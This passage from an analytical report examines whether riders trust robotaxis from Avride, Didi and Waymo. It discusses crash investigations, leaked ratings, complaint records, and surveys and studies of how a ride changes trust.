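The self-driving business split from Yandex in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, and now operates from Austin, Texas, as Avride. *Hyundai partners with Avride on Ioniq 5 robotaxis* (James, 2025) reported a new agreement with Hyundai Motor for up to 100 electric Ioniq 5 cars. Avride began offering public rides in Dallas through Uber in December 2025, with an operator in the driver's seat.

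By November 2026, Avride had given more than 100,000 rides and had over 200 cars. In *100,000 robotaxi rides from the company you've never heard of* (Koetsier, 2026), its chief commercial officer, Sergei Kirillov, said that about 92% of rider feedback was positive and that people almost never declined a ride when Uber matched them with an Avride car. Riders may accept because they trust the car, because they trust the operator, or because they don't want to wait for another car. Avride plans to remove the operators in 2027.

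In May 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into 16 crashes involving Avride cars in Dallas and Austin, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. Investigators watched videos of each crash, and NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes the cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for traffic ahead and hitting stationary objects. An operator was supervising in every case. Avride replied that most of the cars were moving slowly and that other road users had triggered many of the incidents, according to Carrier Management (2026).

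In August, Avride filed a recall for 223 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the company acknowledged that its cars could move into the next lane with so little warning that the operator might not have time to prevent a collision. A passenger who felt safe because somebody was at the wheel had therefore overestimated that person's ability to step in.

Avride had installed the main software fix across its fleet by April 27, nine days before NHTSA opened its investigation, so it can fairly argue that it had already corrected the fault. It had reported individual crashes as the rules require, but it formally declared a safety defect only after NHTSA had asked about the pattern.

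Riders may not have heard about any of this. In the November interview, Koetsier said he hadn't seen news of any major incident involving Avride. Kirillov agreed there had been none, and declined to share safety figures until the company had enough data to support them statistically.

### Didi in Shanghai and Guangzhou

Didi opened its pilot in Shanghai's Jiading District on June 27, 2020. Users of its app aged 18 to 70 could sign up for a free ride, and more than 10,000 did within days, according to Sixth Tone's *Look, Hal, No Hands! Robotaxis Rolled Out in Suburban Shanghai*. Global Times' *Didi Chuxing opens autonomous driving trials to public in Shanghai* reported that passengers signed a consent form. The cars followed a six-kilometre loop between an exhibition centre and a hotel, with a driver at the wheel. Staff monitored the cars and the roads from a control centre, according to Chen's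 *Didi Tests Robotaxi Service in Shanghai* (2020). Didi would not disclose how many cars it was running in the area.

One passenger, local resident Wu You, told Sixth Tone that the ride was interesting but "half-baked", because the quiet streets were unlike the rest of Shanghai. Wu would use the service again, but not when in a hurry, since the car slowed at every junction and crossing even when no one was there. Wu believed that a computer reacts better than a human in an emergency, but would still keep away from self-driving cars when driving.

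Didi took more than five years to go from this supervised loop to a 24-hour driverless trial, which it opened in part of Guangzhou on December 1, 2025. Pandaily's *Didi Autonomous Driving Launches 24/7 Fully Unmanned Robotaxi Trial in Guangzhou* (2025) reports that people could book rides through Didi's app. In January 2026, Didi received its first R2 robotaxis, developed with the carmaker GAC Aion. In August, DiDi Autonomous Driving (2026) announced that the R2 was carrying passengers without a driver in selected areas of Beijing and Guangzhou.

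Didi publishes little that outsiders could use to judge the service. The Chinese version of the August announcement, *滴滴自动驾驶新一代车型开启载客测试服务* (2026), describes the car's 33 sensors, reclining seats and 17.3-inch screen, and calls its road tests safe and stable. It does not give the fleet size, fares or number of crashes.

In December 2026, a news summary on DoNews' *滴滴自动驾驶* credited Didi with more than 2,300 days of safe operating experience as the company prepared to expand into Europe. That is roughly the time since the Shanghai pilot opened. A count of days doesn't measure how safe a fleet is, because it rises by one each day whether the company runs ten cars or a thousand. To judge safety, outsiders would need the number of crashes and the miles driven.

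### What the pilots could show about trust

The three pilots started out as follows:

| | Waymo, 2017 | Yandex, 2018 | Didi, 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Riders | Hundreds, chosen from applicants | About 100 who agreed to take part | App users aged 18 to 70 who signed up |
| Area | About twice the size of San Francisco | Set destinations in a small city | A six-kilometre loop |
| Employee in the car | Behind the wheel | In the passenger seat | Behind the wheel |
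| Price | Free | Free | Free |
| Speaking publicly | Forbidden by contract | No restriction announced | No restriction announced |

Everyone who took part had volunteered. All of Waymo's applicants said they wanted to try self-driving technology, and the company favoured those who would use it most. This was sensible for studying daily use but poorly suited to measuring public opinion. Didi's 10,000 requests show that many people were curious about a free ride, but not how residents who never signed up felt. Even before their first ride, participants may also have trusted the cars more than their neighbours did, a selection effect.

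The riders' confidence is hard to interpret because employees were in the cars with them. A safety driver checks and controls the car on the passenger's behalf, so the passenger has less need to trust it. Carl, a Waymo rider who spoke to Futurism, trusted the car to reach the destination and the person behind the wheel "to keep me safe in the meantime". Waymo's driverless rides from 2019 were a better test of trust in the car itself, and so are Didi's current trials. Avride has not yet offered the public a driverless ride.

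The companies also controlled most of the evidence about how riders felt. In November 2020, Waymo described how it surveyed and interviewed passengers and reviewed their ratings, but it published no scores, and some ratings became public only through a leak. Avride's own 92% figure measures satisfaction, which could reflect a clean car or a short wait as much as trust. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes, but no regulator requires them to report how much passengers trust the cars, so outsiders know more about Avride's crashes than about its passengers' confidence.

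No independent survey covered Waymo's early riders as a group, and apparently none covered any of the passengers in Yandex's and Didi's first pilots. Still, some people were willing to rely on the cars for ordinary trips. Waymo's riders used them to get to work, school and medical appointments, which takes more confidence than a single novelty ride around a loop. But for at least the first two years, a Waymo employee was at the wheel.

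## What do riders complain about, and do complaints mean distrust?

Waymo's early passengers complained about hard braking, slow routes and long walks after the drop-off, but many of them still liked the service. Some later complaints were far more serious, including from passengers whose car drove them through roadworks or stood still while strangers attacked it. A complaint shows that a ride fell short of the passenger's expectations, but they may still be willing to depend on the car again.

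### The ratings that leaked in 2019

Amir Efrati of The Information, a technology news site, reviewed two sets of Waymo's internal passenger feedback in 2019. The first covered about 2,500 rides from the first three months of the year, when several hundred Phoenix-area residents used the service with a safety driver at the wheel. Most riders had nice things to say after a ride, but close to 40% of the time passengers complained through the app.

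The second set covered more than 10,500 rides in July and part of August, in suburban Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Phoenix passengers rated 70% of their trips five stars out of five. The Information found that negative feedback there had dropped by 10 percentage points since the start of the year. One passenger said the awkward end of a ride felt like getting a lift from his dad, and others arrived late for work. Another admired how the car coped with "idiot drivers".

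In *Test Riders in Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Won't Stop Complaining*, Robitzki reported that 10% of passengers in Phoenix and 35% in Silicon Valley complained about sudden stops and excessive braking. One Waymo employee felt so carsick that they nearly pressed the button to make the car pull over. Another 7% of passengers said the car had left them between 50 feet and half a mile from their destination. Passengers also mentioned roundabout routes and shaky driving.

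### What share of the rides went well?

Some reports applied the 70% figure to all 10,500 rides, as Hawkins did in *Waymo's robot taxi service is improving, but riders still have complaints*, but The Information gave it for Phoenix alone. About 6,100 of the rides took place there. The other 4,400 or so were in the Bay Area, where Waymo employees were the passengers and 47% of rides drew a complaint. If the remaining 53% got five stars, the combined share is:

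(0.70 × 6,100 + 0.53 × 4,400) / 10,500 = 6,602 / 10,500 ≈ 63%

For 70% to hold across both places, Phoenix passengers would have had to give five stars to about 82% of their trips.

Even the 63% is only a rough estimate, because the 70% and the 47% may not measure the same thing. The 70% is based on star ratings. Digital Trends' *Waymo's test riders offer honest opinions on its robo-taxi service* describes the 47% as rides rated below five stars, but Brad Templeton's blog post *Is Waymo's 70% satisfaction score bad news or good news* (2019) describes it as rides with some problem. A passenger can report a problem and still give five stars, or give four stars without reporting anything. According to Hawkins, Waymo counted any rating below five stars as negative, so a mildly pleased passenger and a frightened one could end up in the same group.

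The two groups of passengers also differed. The Phoenix riders were members of the public, some of them paying, whereas an employee told The Information that Waymo encouraged its staff to be tough reviewers. Bay Area roads were narrower and busier than those in Phoenix, with more cyclists and pedestrians.

Braking alone could explain why low ratings were more common in the Bay Area than in Phoenix. In Phoenix, 30% of rides got fewer than five stars and 10% drew complaints about braking, compared with 47% and 35% in the Bay Area. If every passenger who complained about braking also gave fewer than five stars, about 20% of Phoenix rides and 12% of Bay Area rides got low ratings only for other reasons. If Bay Area passengers were just tougher reviewers, every kind of complaint should have been more common there, so the difference probably owes a good deal to how the cars drove on busier streets.

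The leaked data may also leave out some rides. *Waymo's robotaxi pilot surpassed 6,200 riders in its first month in California* (2019) reports that the company completed 4,678 passenger trips in the state in July, more than the leaked Bay Area total for July and part of August. The state filing may have counted trips differently, or the leak may have omitted trips without feedback. If it did omit them, and most passengers who skipped the feedback form had nothing to report, the leaked figures overstate how often things went wrong.

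### A good score for a prototype, and a near-collision

Templeton, who worked on Google's car project from 2010 to 2013 and owned some Alphabet stock, called the 70% a triumph for such a difficult product. Many successful businesses get fewer top ratings. Passengers often give Uber drivers five stars to avoid hurting their feelings, but they don't have that worry with a robotaxi, so it may score lower than a human driver even when the rides are equally good.

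Templeton also argued that passengers would put up with slow routes and awkward drop-offs if the service cost half as much as Uber, especially if the app warned them in advance. Templeton treated problems of safety or fear differently, because even a taxi that drove safely 99.99% of the time would be unacceptable.

Riders' ratings do not clearly separate safety problems from awkward driving. In early March 2019, a Phoenix passenger wrote that the car had "tried to turn left into oncoming traffic" and that the safety driver had to avoid a collision. On the same trip, the car got too close to another vehicle, slowed to a crawl and made an unnecessary lane change. The safety driver took over twice, but the passenger gave the ride four stars, according to The Information.

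The passenger may have been rating the whole trip, including the employee who prevented the crash, or may have been lenient because the car was experimental. Either way, the passenger rated a ride with a near-collision higher than many passengers would rate a safe ride that made them sick, so an average star rating is a poor guide to crash risk.

### Complaints since 2024

Passengers still complain about the driving, but not always because it is too cautious. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reported that Waymo's cars had long been "achingly cautious" but by December 2025 were making illegal U-turns and accelerating hard when the light turned green. A more assertive car may get people to work on time, but it may also frighten some riders who would have tolerated a slow one. Hively (2026), in *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*,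 reported that some riders had experienced sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes as Waymo, Zoox and Tesla expanded.

San Francisco resident Elliot Slade had a much worse ride in May 2026. About five minutes into a trip on Highway 101, his Waymo reached a construction zone, where it "went through the cones and then sped up", Slade said in ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). ABC7 News' *Trapped in a haywire Waymo* reports that a highway patrol car chased the Waymo, with someone shouting "Stop Waymo", before the Waymo left the freeway and drove into a residential area.

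Other passengers get stuck because the car will not move. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area affected by a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. The commission had asked whether any of the stopped cars had passengers inside. Waymo did not say how many people were in the cars, but described its procedures for stalled rides. It tells riders to stay seated with their belts on, but lets them use their own judgment about getting out, and support staff contact riders when the software detects an interruption.

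#### Attacks and harassment

Some of the most alarming complaints are about people outside the car. In January 2026, a man spent about six minutes punching the windows of a stopped Waymo in San Francisco, trying to lift it and threatening to kill the three riders. Doug Fulop, one of the riders, described the attack to The New York Times, according to Hoodline's *When Waymo's Safest Feature Becomes a Trap* (2026). The car drove away only after the man moved far enough from its sensors.

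In May, two vandals attacked a Waymo in the city's Marina district while Sherman Watson was in the front passenger seat. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that for about ten minutes, as the windscreen shattered, Watson could not sound the horn or get customer service to move the car. Waymo later refused his request for video because it saw no proper legal basis for releasing it. That policy can protect other people whom the cameras record, but it left Watson without the best evidence of the crime.

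Women had described similar problems in 2024. A group of men in another car followed a robotaxi taking a woman named Stephanie and her sister home late at night, honking and shouting at them. Stephanie said she could have asked a human driver to take another route, according to AutoConnectedCar's *San Fran Waymo Robotaxis Are Not Safe for Women & Dog Holders* (2024).

In these cases, the needs of passengers and pedestrians conflict. Pedestrians need to know that the car will not drive at anyone standing in front of it, but an attacker can use the same behaviour to trap passengers. A human driver can honk, reverse or judge that it is safe to edge forward. The passenger safety plan that regulators approved for Waymo in August 2026 includes an on-screen prompt for urgent help and lets support agents arrange a replacement ride, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition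 of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). A faster connection to an agent would help a frightened passenger but would not clear a path for the car.

#### Pick-ups, dirt, cameras and access

*A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (Deng and He, 2026) describes everyday annoyances in China in more detail. The researchers interviewed 18 riders aged 19 to 29, 16 of whom had used Baidu's Apollo Go, and took 22 rides themselves. The riders disliked over-cautious driving, fixed pick-up and drop-off points and dirty cars, and were unsure what to do in an emergency. But one liked the fixed pick-up point, because drivers for the ride-hailing service Didi sometimes call and ask passengers to walk somewhere else. On one of the researchers' own rides, the car set off before the seat belt was fastened.

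Dirt is a problem in the US too, since there is no driver to notice what the last passenger left behind. Sarah Vasile, who often rides with Waymo in Los Angeles, has found rubbish and alcohol in the cars, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. Many riders post pictures of the mess but take the ride anyway.

The riders in China tended to be indifferent to data collection, although they knew the cars monitored them. Some assumed that the cabin camera was only for calls and did not record, which Deng and He treated as a misunderstanding. In the US, Waymo's privacy policy allows it to receive a rider's name, email address and profile picture from a linked Google account, and trip requests and location data from partner apps. Few complaints about privacy could mean that riders do not mind being recorded or that they do not know how much the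 company collects.

Disabled riders have their own reasons to welcome driverless taxis and to be disappointed by them. LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired, the Foundation Fighting Blindness and the National Federation of the Blind of California all backed Waymo's latest expansion in the state. The approved safety plan includes honks that help blind riders find their car and lets riders change the pick-up point in real time. These groups' support does not show how well the service works for wheelchair users. A better measure is the number of requests for wheelchair-accessible vehicles that a company fails to meet. California requires this number in reports on pilot programmes, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*. The count includes people who could not get a ride and never complained.

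### Who keeps count?

California has some of the most detailed public records of rider complaints. Its Public Utilities Commission requires companies that run driverless passenger services to collect, answer and keep passengers' complaints. Companies reported only quarterly totals until *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) required them to list each incident with its time and place. They must also give the type of complaint, such as safety, pick-up and drop-off, accessibility or customer service, and note any claim of harassment or assault. The rule also applies to free pilots with more than 300 passenger trips a quarter. The commission reasoned that complaints may reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt.

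The resulting complaint rate is very low. Waymo had 13.0 complaints per 100,000 California trips in the last quarter of 2025, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, which compiles the filings. Platform Aeronaut, which also compiles them, counts about 3.75 million trips that quarter, which implies roughly 490 complaints. In early 2019, Phoenix passengers complained on close to 40% of rides, or almost 40,000 per 100,000.

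The two figures probably count different things, because Waymo's cars have improved a great deal since then, but not enough to explain a 3,000-fold difference. Waymo's *Feedback* page directs riders to one part of the app for comments and another for complaints about the service, which go to the support team. If only those complaints reach the regulator, the state's figures leave out a passenger who gives three stars and mentions hard braking. The filings also show 7.1 collisions per 100,000 trips, or more than one for every two complaints, so the complaint count seems too low to include everything passengers disliked.

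The state figures have other weaknesses. The company decides how to classify a complaint, and it has asked the commission to keep parts of its reports confidential. In April 2024, Waymo corrected its incidents and complaints file for autumn 2023 because it had overcounted citations and collisions. Some complaints probably come from people outside the car, since the commission's categories include lane blocking.

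Other official records contain even less about passengers. California's DMV collects reports of collisions, so a passenger who was carsick or trapped in a stalled car would not appear in them. NHTSA requires fuller reports than the state does, according to The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, but those are also about crashes. NHTSA and the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection, also accept complaints from the public. But a passenger who was overcharged or dropped at the wrong corner is much more likely to contact the company, so a low count at either agency would not mean riders were happy.

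Cities mostly hear from people who are not passengers. In Austin, complaints about self-driving cars had not slowed by December 2024, according to Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis* (2024). FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo driverless cars in Austin slammed with complaints* reported that police, firefighters and residents made most of the complaints about Waymo there. CNN's review of hundreds of incidents drew on police reports, lawsuits, city complaints and social media videos, according to SFist's *Report as Waymo works to solve problems it creates new ones* (2026). These sources favour events that block a street, lead to a legal claim or look dramatic on film, so they are unlikely to include something like a missed turn.

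### Complaints and the grounds for trust

Complaints about the same ride can touch different grounds for trust: the car's ability, the company's benevolence or its integrity.

| Complaint | Ground it mainly touches | What a rider might conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard braking, detours, distant drop-offs | Ability | The car is safe enough but not a very good taxi |
| A near-collision or a drive through roadworks | Ability | The car could injure me |
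| A dirty car | Benevolence | The company does not look after its passengers |
| No effective help during an attack | Ability and benevolence | I am on my own if something goes wrong |
| Refusal to release video to a victim | Benevolence and integrity | The company puts itself first |
| Unclear recording or data sharing | Integrity | The company has not been open with me |

Most complaints probably fall in the first row and do the least harm to trust, because a rider can feel sure of arriving safely and still object to walking half a mile. The rarer complaints further down are more damaging. A software update may fix a car that misidentified a traffic cone, but an apology and a free ride may not convince a passenger that someone will help in an emergency once they have stopped believing it.

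A complaint can also come from trusting the car too much. Avedikian, a music educator, told Michigan Public (2024) about a robotaxi that signalled left at a junction and then did not turn. Avedikian does the same "all the time" as a driver, but had expected the robot to be perfect. Someone who expects the car to be perfect will find more to complain about than someone who expects it to drive like an ordinary taxi, even if both trust it enough to ride in it.

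### Do riders who complain stop riding?

Some people who find fault with robotaxis keep using them. A year after Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Arizona, eight customers told CNN that they were generally very satisfied and preferred it to Uber, Lyft or owning a car. McFarland's article, *Waymo's self-driving taxi struggles with left turns and puddles*, also described those faults. In Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026), one reader remained a fan despite the cars' faults, while another doubted that the cars were as safe as the company suggested. These people chose to speak to a reporter or write to a newsletter, so their accounts show that complaints and loyalty can go together, but not how often they do.

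The 2019 Bay Area ratings also suggest that complaints don't necessarily mean distrust. Waymo employees complained more than the public did, and one called a ride "downright alarming", but people who work for a robotaxi company are unlikely to be its most distrustful passengers. They complained partly because their employer wanted them to, and because they had reason to think someone would act on what they wrote.

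People who lose trust may stop riding without complaining, so a company's complaint rate can fall as it loses customers. Studies of current riders can miss these people too. Deng and He recruited only people who had taken a robotaxi within the past six months, which excluded anyone who had given up earlier. Eight of their 18 participants had taken no more than three rides. Some may have stopped because they did not like the car, but Deng and He also found that curiosity and discounts had drawn people in, and a rider who leaves when the discounts end has not necessarily lost trust. One rider paid seven or eight yuan for a trip that would have cost about 30 by taxi.

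Frightening or humiliating experiences probably drive away more riders than detours do. The complaint records above cannot test this, because they do not follow individual riders from a complaint to their next booking. A company with both sets of records could, but it would have to account for frequent riders having more chances to complain. At the early 2019 rate of 40%, and if each ride were independent of the last, the chance of complaining at least once would be 40% for someone who rode once and 99% for someone who rode ten times. Almost all regular customers would have complained, and a careless analyst would conclude that complaining makes people ride more. A fair test would take riders with similar histories and compare how many booked again just after a bad trip with how many did so just after an uneventful one.

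## Does riding in a driverless taxi make people trust it?

A first ride probably makes people more willing to trust a robotaxi, at least for a while, but by much less than comparisons of riders and non-riders suggest. Companies and pollsters often treat the difference between the two groups as the effect of riding. In CBS News' *How self-driving cars could fuel a shift in ridesharing*, Waymo's head of sustainability, Adam Lenz, said that people who experience the technology use and trust it more. JD Power's *Robotaxis vs. Rideshare Vehicles* describes consumers as gaining confidence "after just one ride", but its figures compare riders with a separate group who had never ridden.

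### The gap between riders and non-riders

Three US surveys found a wide gap. Batur and Pendyala asked about comfort with riding alone. Bishop reports that Pew's researchers asked about comfort with riding in general, and JD Power's *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024) measured confidence.

| Survey | Answer | Riders | Non-riders | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heartbeat survey, February–March 2026 | Comfortable riding alone | 72% | 21% | 51 points |
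| Pew, February 2026 | Extremely or very comfortable riding | 40% | 5% | 35 points |
| JD Power, August 2024 | Confident riding in a fully automated vehicle | 76% | 20% | 56 points |

These gaps are too large to be due to chance. Only about 250 of Pew's respondents had ridden, so the 40% figure has a margin of error of at least six points, far less than the 35-point gap. Pew's figures are lower than the others partly because they leave out people who were "somewhat comfortable".

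JD Power's 20% figure comes from people across the country, many of whom live far from any robotaxi. A fairer comparison is with non-riders who had seen the cars operating in their own cities. Of these, 34% were confident, which reduces the gap with riders from 56 points to 42.

A year earlier, JD Power had asked riders how their own trust changed. *Most Consumers Not Embracing Robotaxis in Their Community* reports that 47% gained trust during a ride, 51% kept an already high level of trust and 2% lost trust. These answers address the effect of riding more directly, but they depend on riders remembering how they felt beforehand. JD Power also surveyed only 408 people in Phoenix and San Francisco, including non-riders, so the 2% represents eight people at most.

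The most useful of these figures may be the 51% of riders who said they had trusted the technology highly before they got in. Only 20% of consumers nationally were comfortable with companies testing automated vehicles near them. Nearly 60% of riders, and about the same share of non-riders, did not think a robotaxi drove any better than a human.

JD Power planned to ask more about first rides in its 2026 robotaxi study, which added Austin to the five cities covered in 2024. It planned to release the data in spring 2026 and sells them to clients. It does not appear to have published figures on riders' trust from this study or from a 2025 edition.

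### Why the gap is not the effect of riding

Some of the gap is a selection effect, since people who already trust the cars are more likely to try them. In the Heartbeat survey, men, younger adults and people with more education or income were more comfortable with the cars and also more likely to have ridden in one. Among men, 10.2% had ridden in an autonomous vehicle, compared with 4.1% of women. The share was 12.8% among people aged 25 to 44 and 1.1% among those aged 65 and over. It was 18.1% among people with graduate degrees and 3.1% among those with some college or an associate degree. In the highest-income households it was 12.6%, compared with 3.4% in the lowest.

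These traits probably explain only part of the gap, because having ridden predicts comfort better than any of them does. Batur and Pendyala concluded that nothing matters more than firsthand experience. But a strong predictor isn't necessarily a cause. Owning a tent is probably a better predictor of enjoying camping than age or income is, mainly because people who enjoy camping buy tents.

People can be enthusiastic about driverless taxis before trying one. Waymo's *Seeing is believing* describes a survey in which 82% of respondents in Phoenix were interested in taking a ride, although only 14% had ever been inside a self-driving vehicle. Every respondent identified as informed about the technology and favourable towards it, so the results don't represent Phoenix as a whole.

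A free autonomous shuttle in Providence, Rhode Island, also attracted people unlike the wider public. According to The Policy Lab's *Will you let a robot give you a ride?*, about four in five people familiar with the shuttle were interested in riding it. In state and national surveys, only 28% had any interest in riding an autonomous vehicle. The researchers interviewed passengers on board and nearby community members who were easy to reach, so they probably heard more from people who were already curious.

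The wording of a survey can widen the gap further. Batur and Pendyala told people to answer from their expectations or, if they had any, their experiences. A rider could remember an easy trip across town, while a non-rider had to imagine a ride and might picture a freeway or a crash from the news.

Selection could account for much of the 51-point gap. If, hypothetically, 60% of the people who later rode were already comfortable with riding alone and 72% were comfortable afterwards, riding would have added 12 points, and the other 39 would have existed beforehand. In a sample of 1,000 people with 70 riders, the number of comfortable riders would have risen from 42 to about 50. Nobody knows the starting figure for the Heartbeat riders, but 60% is plausible, given that 51% of JD Power's riders recalled high trust before their ride.

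### How far could riding move national opinion?

Even if riding caused the whole gap, it could not yet have changed national opinion much, because so few people have ridden. About 7% of the adults in the Heartbeat survey had done so. Combining the two groups gives:

0.07 × 72% + 0.93 × 21% ≈ 24.6%

This is almost exactly the survey's national figure of 24.7%, and it is less than four points above the level for non-riders. Doubling the share of riders to 14% would give:

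0.14 × 72% + 0.86 × 21% ≈ 28.1%

That is another rise of less than four points, and it assumes that new riders would become as comfortable as existing ones. If riding adds only 12 points, as in the invented case, doubling ridership would raise the national figure by about 0.8 points, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. Even on the most generous assumption, about 57% of adults would have to ride before half the country was comfortable.

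This may help explain why JD Power's national confidence index stayed flat between 2024 and 2026 while Waymo's weekly rides grew about tenfold.

The calculation leaves out what riders tell their friends. In JD Power's 2023 survey, 81% of non-riders wanted to hear about other people's experiences before riding, and 37% of consumers attributed their interest in robotaxis to a recommendation from a friend or colleague. One good ride could therefore influence several people. But if word of mouth had a large effect, the national index should have risen by now, unless bad news offset it.

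### Before and after a robotaxi ride

Short of an experiment with a control group, measuring the same people before and after a ride is the best way to separate the effect of riding from differences in who chooses to ride. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploration of Users' Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, measured 30 people in Guangzhou this way, none of whom had ridden in an autonomous vehicle before. Between October and December 2023, each took a Pony.ai driverless taxi 15 kilometres through ordinary city streets, a trip of about 40 minutes.

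The participants filled in a six-item trust questionnaire before and after the ride. Their average score rose by 0.74 points on a scale from 1 to 7 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.13). That is about an eighth of the scale's range, a real but modest improvement for a single ride.

Only the men became more willing to use and pay for the service. Wang and colleagues suggested that companies offer a free or discounted first ride, but by their own figures this might not persuade women to become customers.

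Several features of the study could have made the effect look larger than it would be for the public. The participants were 18 to 36 years old, and two-thirds were men. Two experimenters sat in the car with them, and every ride went smoothly. Nobody took the same trip in an ordinary taxi for comparison, and Wang and colleagues did not check whether the added trust lasted.

Part of the questionnaire also changed between the two measurements. Before the ride, people rated "I would feel safe in the autonomous vehicle", and afterwards they rated whether they *had* felt safe. Someone who felt safe on a quiet afternoon could give a higher score the second time without expecting to feel safer on a wet night. The statements about complex traffic and terrible weather kept the same wording, so their scores would be a stricter test, but the published result is an average of all six items.

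#### What changed people's minds during the ride

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Needs in Fully Driverless Robotaxis*, tracked how trust changed during a ride. They apparently used the same rides, since the route, age range, numbers of men and women and ethics approval all match, so this is not an independent result. Participants rated their trust every two minutes and said what they were thinking. Trust rose steadily for 11 people, fluctuated for 16, stayed constant for two and fell for one.

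People gave smooth, cautious driving as their main reason for trusting the car more. They noticed when it kept a safe distance or gave way to pedestrians and cyclists. The screen also helped, and one passenger was impressed that it displayed a small motorcycle as soon as the rider appeared. Trust fell when the car did something unexpected. One passenger found a lane change "very incomprehensible", and another objected when the car cut across the path of a bus. Eleven people described sudden braking, emergency steering or abrupt lane changes, but some of them had expected a robotaxi to drive this way, and their trust did not change.

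Screens are little help to blind and low-vision passengers. Ma, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Designing for Dignity while Driving*, took 16 blind and low-vision people on a simulated driverless ride, in which a human drove silently and perhaps without their knowledge. The participants began with high "faith" in automated vehicles but needed information during the ride to develop trust, and they preferred to get it by voice.

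#### Six months with Waymo

In a trial in the Phoenix area from September 2019 to March 2020, older and disabled people could choose Waymo within a subsidised taxi programme run by Valley Metro, the regional transit authority. Stopher, Magassy and colleagues (2021) surveyed volunteers before, during and after the trial for *An Evaluation of the Valley Metro–Waymo Automated Vehicle RideChoice Mobility on Demand*. Participants felt safe, made trips they would not otherwise have made, and believed they would be comfortable riding alone without a safety operator.

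Stopher and colleagues also surveyed people who used the taxi programme but not Waymo. This group is a useful comparison but not a true control group, because the Waymo riders had volunteered, and anyone nervous about the cars could keep taking ordinary taxis.

*The Effect of Robo-taxi User Experience on User Acceptance* (2020) reports another field test, which compared passengers with each other. The quality of the journey itself had the strongest link with passengers' overall experience, and satisfied passengers were more accepting of robotaxis. These are only correlations, so good rides may have made people more accepting, or people who already liked the idea may have given higher ratings.

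No published study appears to have assigned robotaxi rides at random. The Policy Lab ran a randomised experiment in Rhode Island and nationally, but it tested news coverage instead of rides. Positive coverage did not affect people's opinions, while negative coverage lowered their interest in riding. The Policy Lab suggested that pilots may win more support than information campaigns do, which is plausible, but its experiment did not test pilots.

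### Shuttles, test tracks and other cars

Studies of other automated vehicles often find larger changes than the Guangzhou study did. *The effect of ride experience on changing opinions toward autonomous vehicle safety* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 166 people who took two rides in a test car at a 2019 summit on automated vehicles in Florida. The share who agreed or strongly agreed that the technology was safe rose from 43% (72 people) before the rides to 79% (131 people) afterwards.

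Two trips around a course about 200 metres long give almost no evidence of how safe a car is in traffic, so the 36-point rise is better evidence of how easily people's opinions move than of what they learned. The participants also had reasons to answer generously. They were attending a conference on automated vehicles, the car's developers collected the answers, and both sets of questions were on one form that people kept until the end.

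Some shuttle pilots measured riders' opinions only after the ride. Shi and colleagues cite one in Arlington, Texas, where 99% of riders felt safe. Without a measurement beforehand, it is unclear how many of them already expected to feel safe.

Drivers can become more trusting too. In *Acceptance and Trust* (2023), 31 drivers tried a commercially released automated car in real traffic for the first time. Their average trust score rose from 4.84 to 6.12, and their mistrust fell from 2.55 to 2.03. These changes are large, but taxi passengers, unlike these drivers, have no controls to fall back on.

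When an employee is aboard, passengers may not know how much of the driving the software does. *Autonomous Shuttle Operating on Highways and Gravel Roads in Rural America* covers 85 people aged 65 and over who rode an automated shuttle in three phases. In the last phase, the automation did 93% of the driving, but passengers estimated its share at 76% on average. They also underestimated its share in the earlier phases, when it was a little under 60%. In Providence, riders were not always sure how often the shuttle's attendant had to take over.

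Passengers also learn more from a ride about the car's ability than about the company's motives. *TRUCE-AV* (2025) surveyed people before and after automated drives on whether the developers had users' best interests in mind, and their answers did not change significantly. The analysis included only 27 people, so it could have missed a small change. But the result makes sense, because gentle braking doesn't show passengers whether the company would be honest with them after a crash.

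### Habituation and over-trust

Habituation means reacting less to something as it becomes familiar. A robotaxi passenger who watches every junction on the first trip may be reading email by the tenth. In a Level 4 taxi this is mostly harmless, because the passenger does not have to watch the road. Over-trust becomes a problem when people still have to act or decide for themselves, such as when they need to fasten a seat belt, or choose whether to take a ride in a flood or step out in front of a moving car.

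Repeated riding encourages over-trust because a long run of good trips feels like strong evidence of safety. It is actually weak evidence, since serious failures are rare. Let *p* be the chance of a collision on any one ride. The chance of taking *n* rides without a collision is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a reasonable upper limit for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 100 rides without a collision, a passenger can be fairly confident only that collisions happen on fewer than about one in 33 rides. To confirm from experience alone that collisions are as rare as Waymo's California rate of about one in 39,000 rides, a passenger would need about 117,000 collision-free rides in a row.

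People's trust can approach the maximum after only a few journeys. In *Effects of an Unexpected and Expected Event on Older Adults’ Autonomic Arousal*, participants' trust rose from 7.11 out of 10 before a set of automated journeys to 9.22 afterwards. After an unexpected stop, it was still 9.16. Participants may have seen the stop as a sign of caution, which would be reasonable. But they also rated the vehicle's reliability close to the top of the scale, and a few journeys could not have shown them how it handles rare emergencies.

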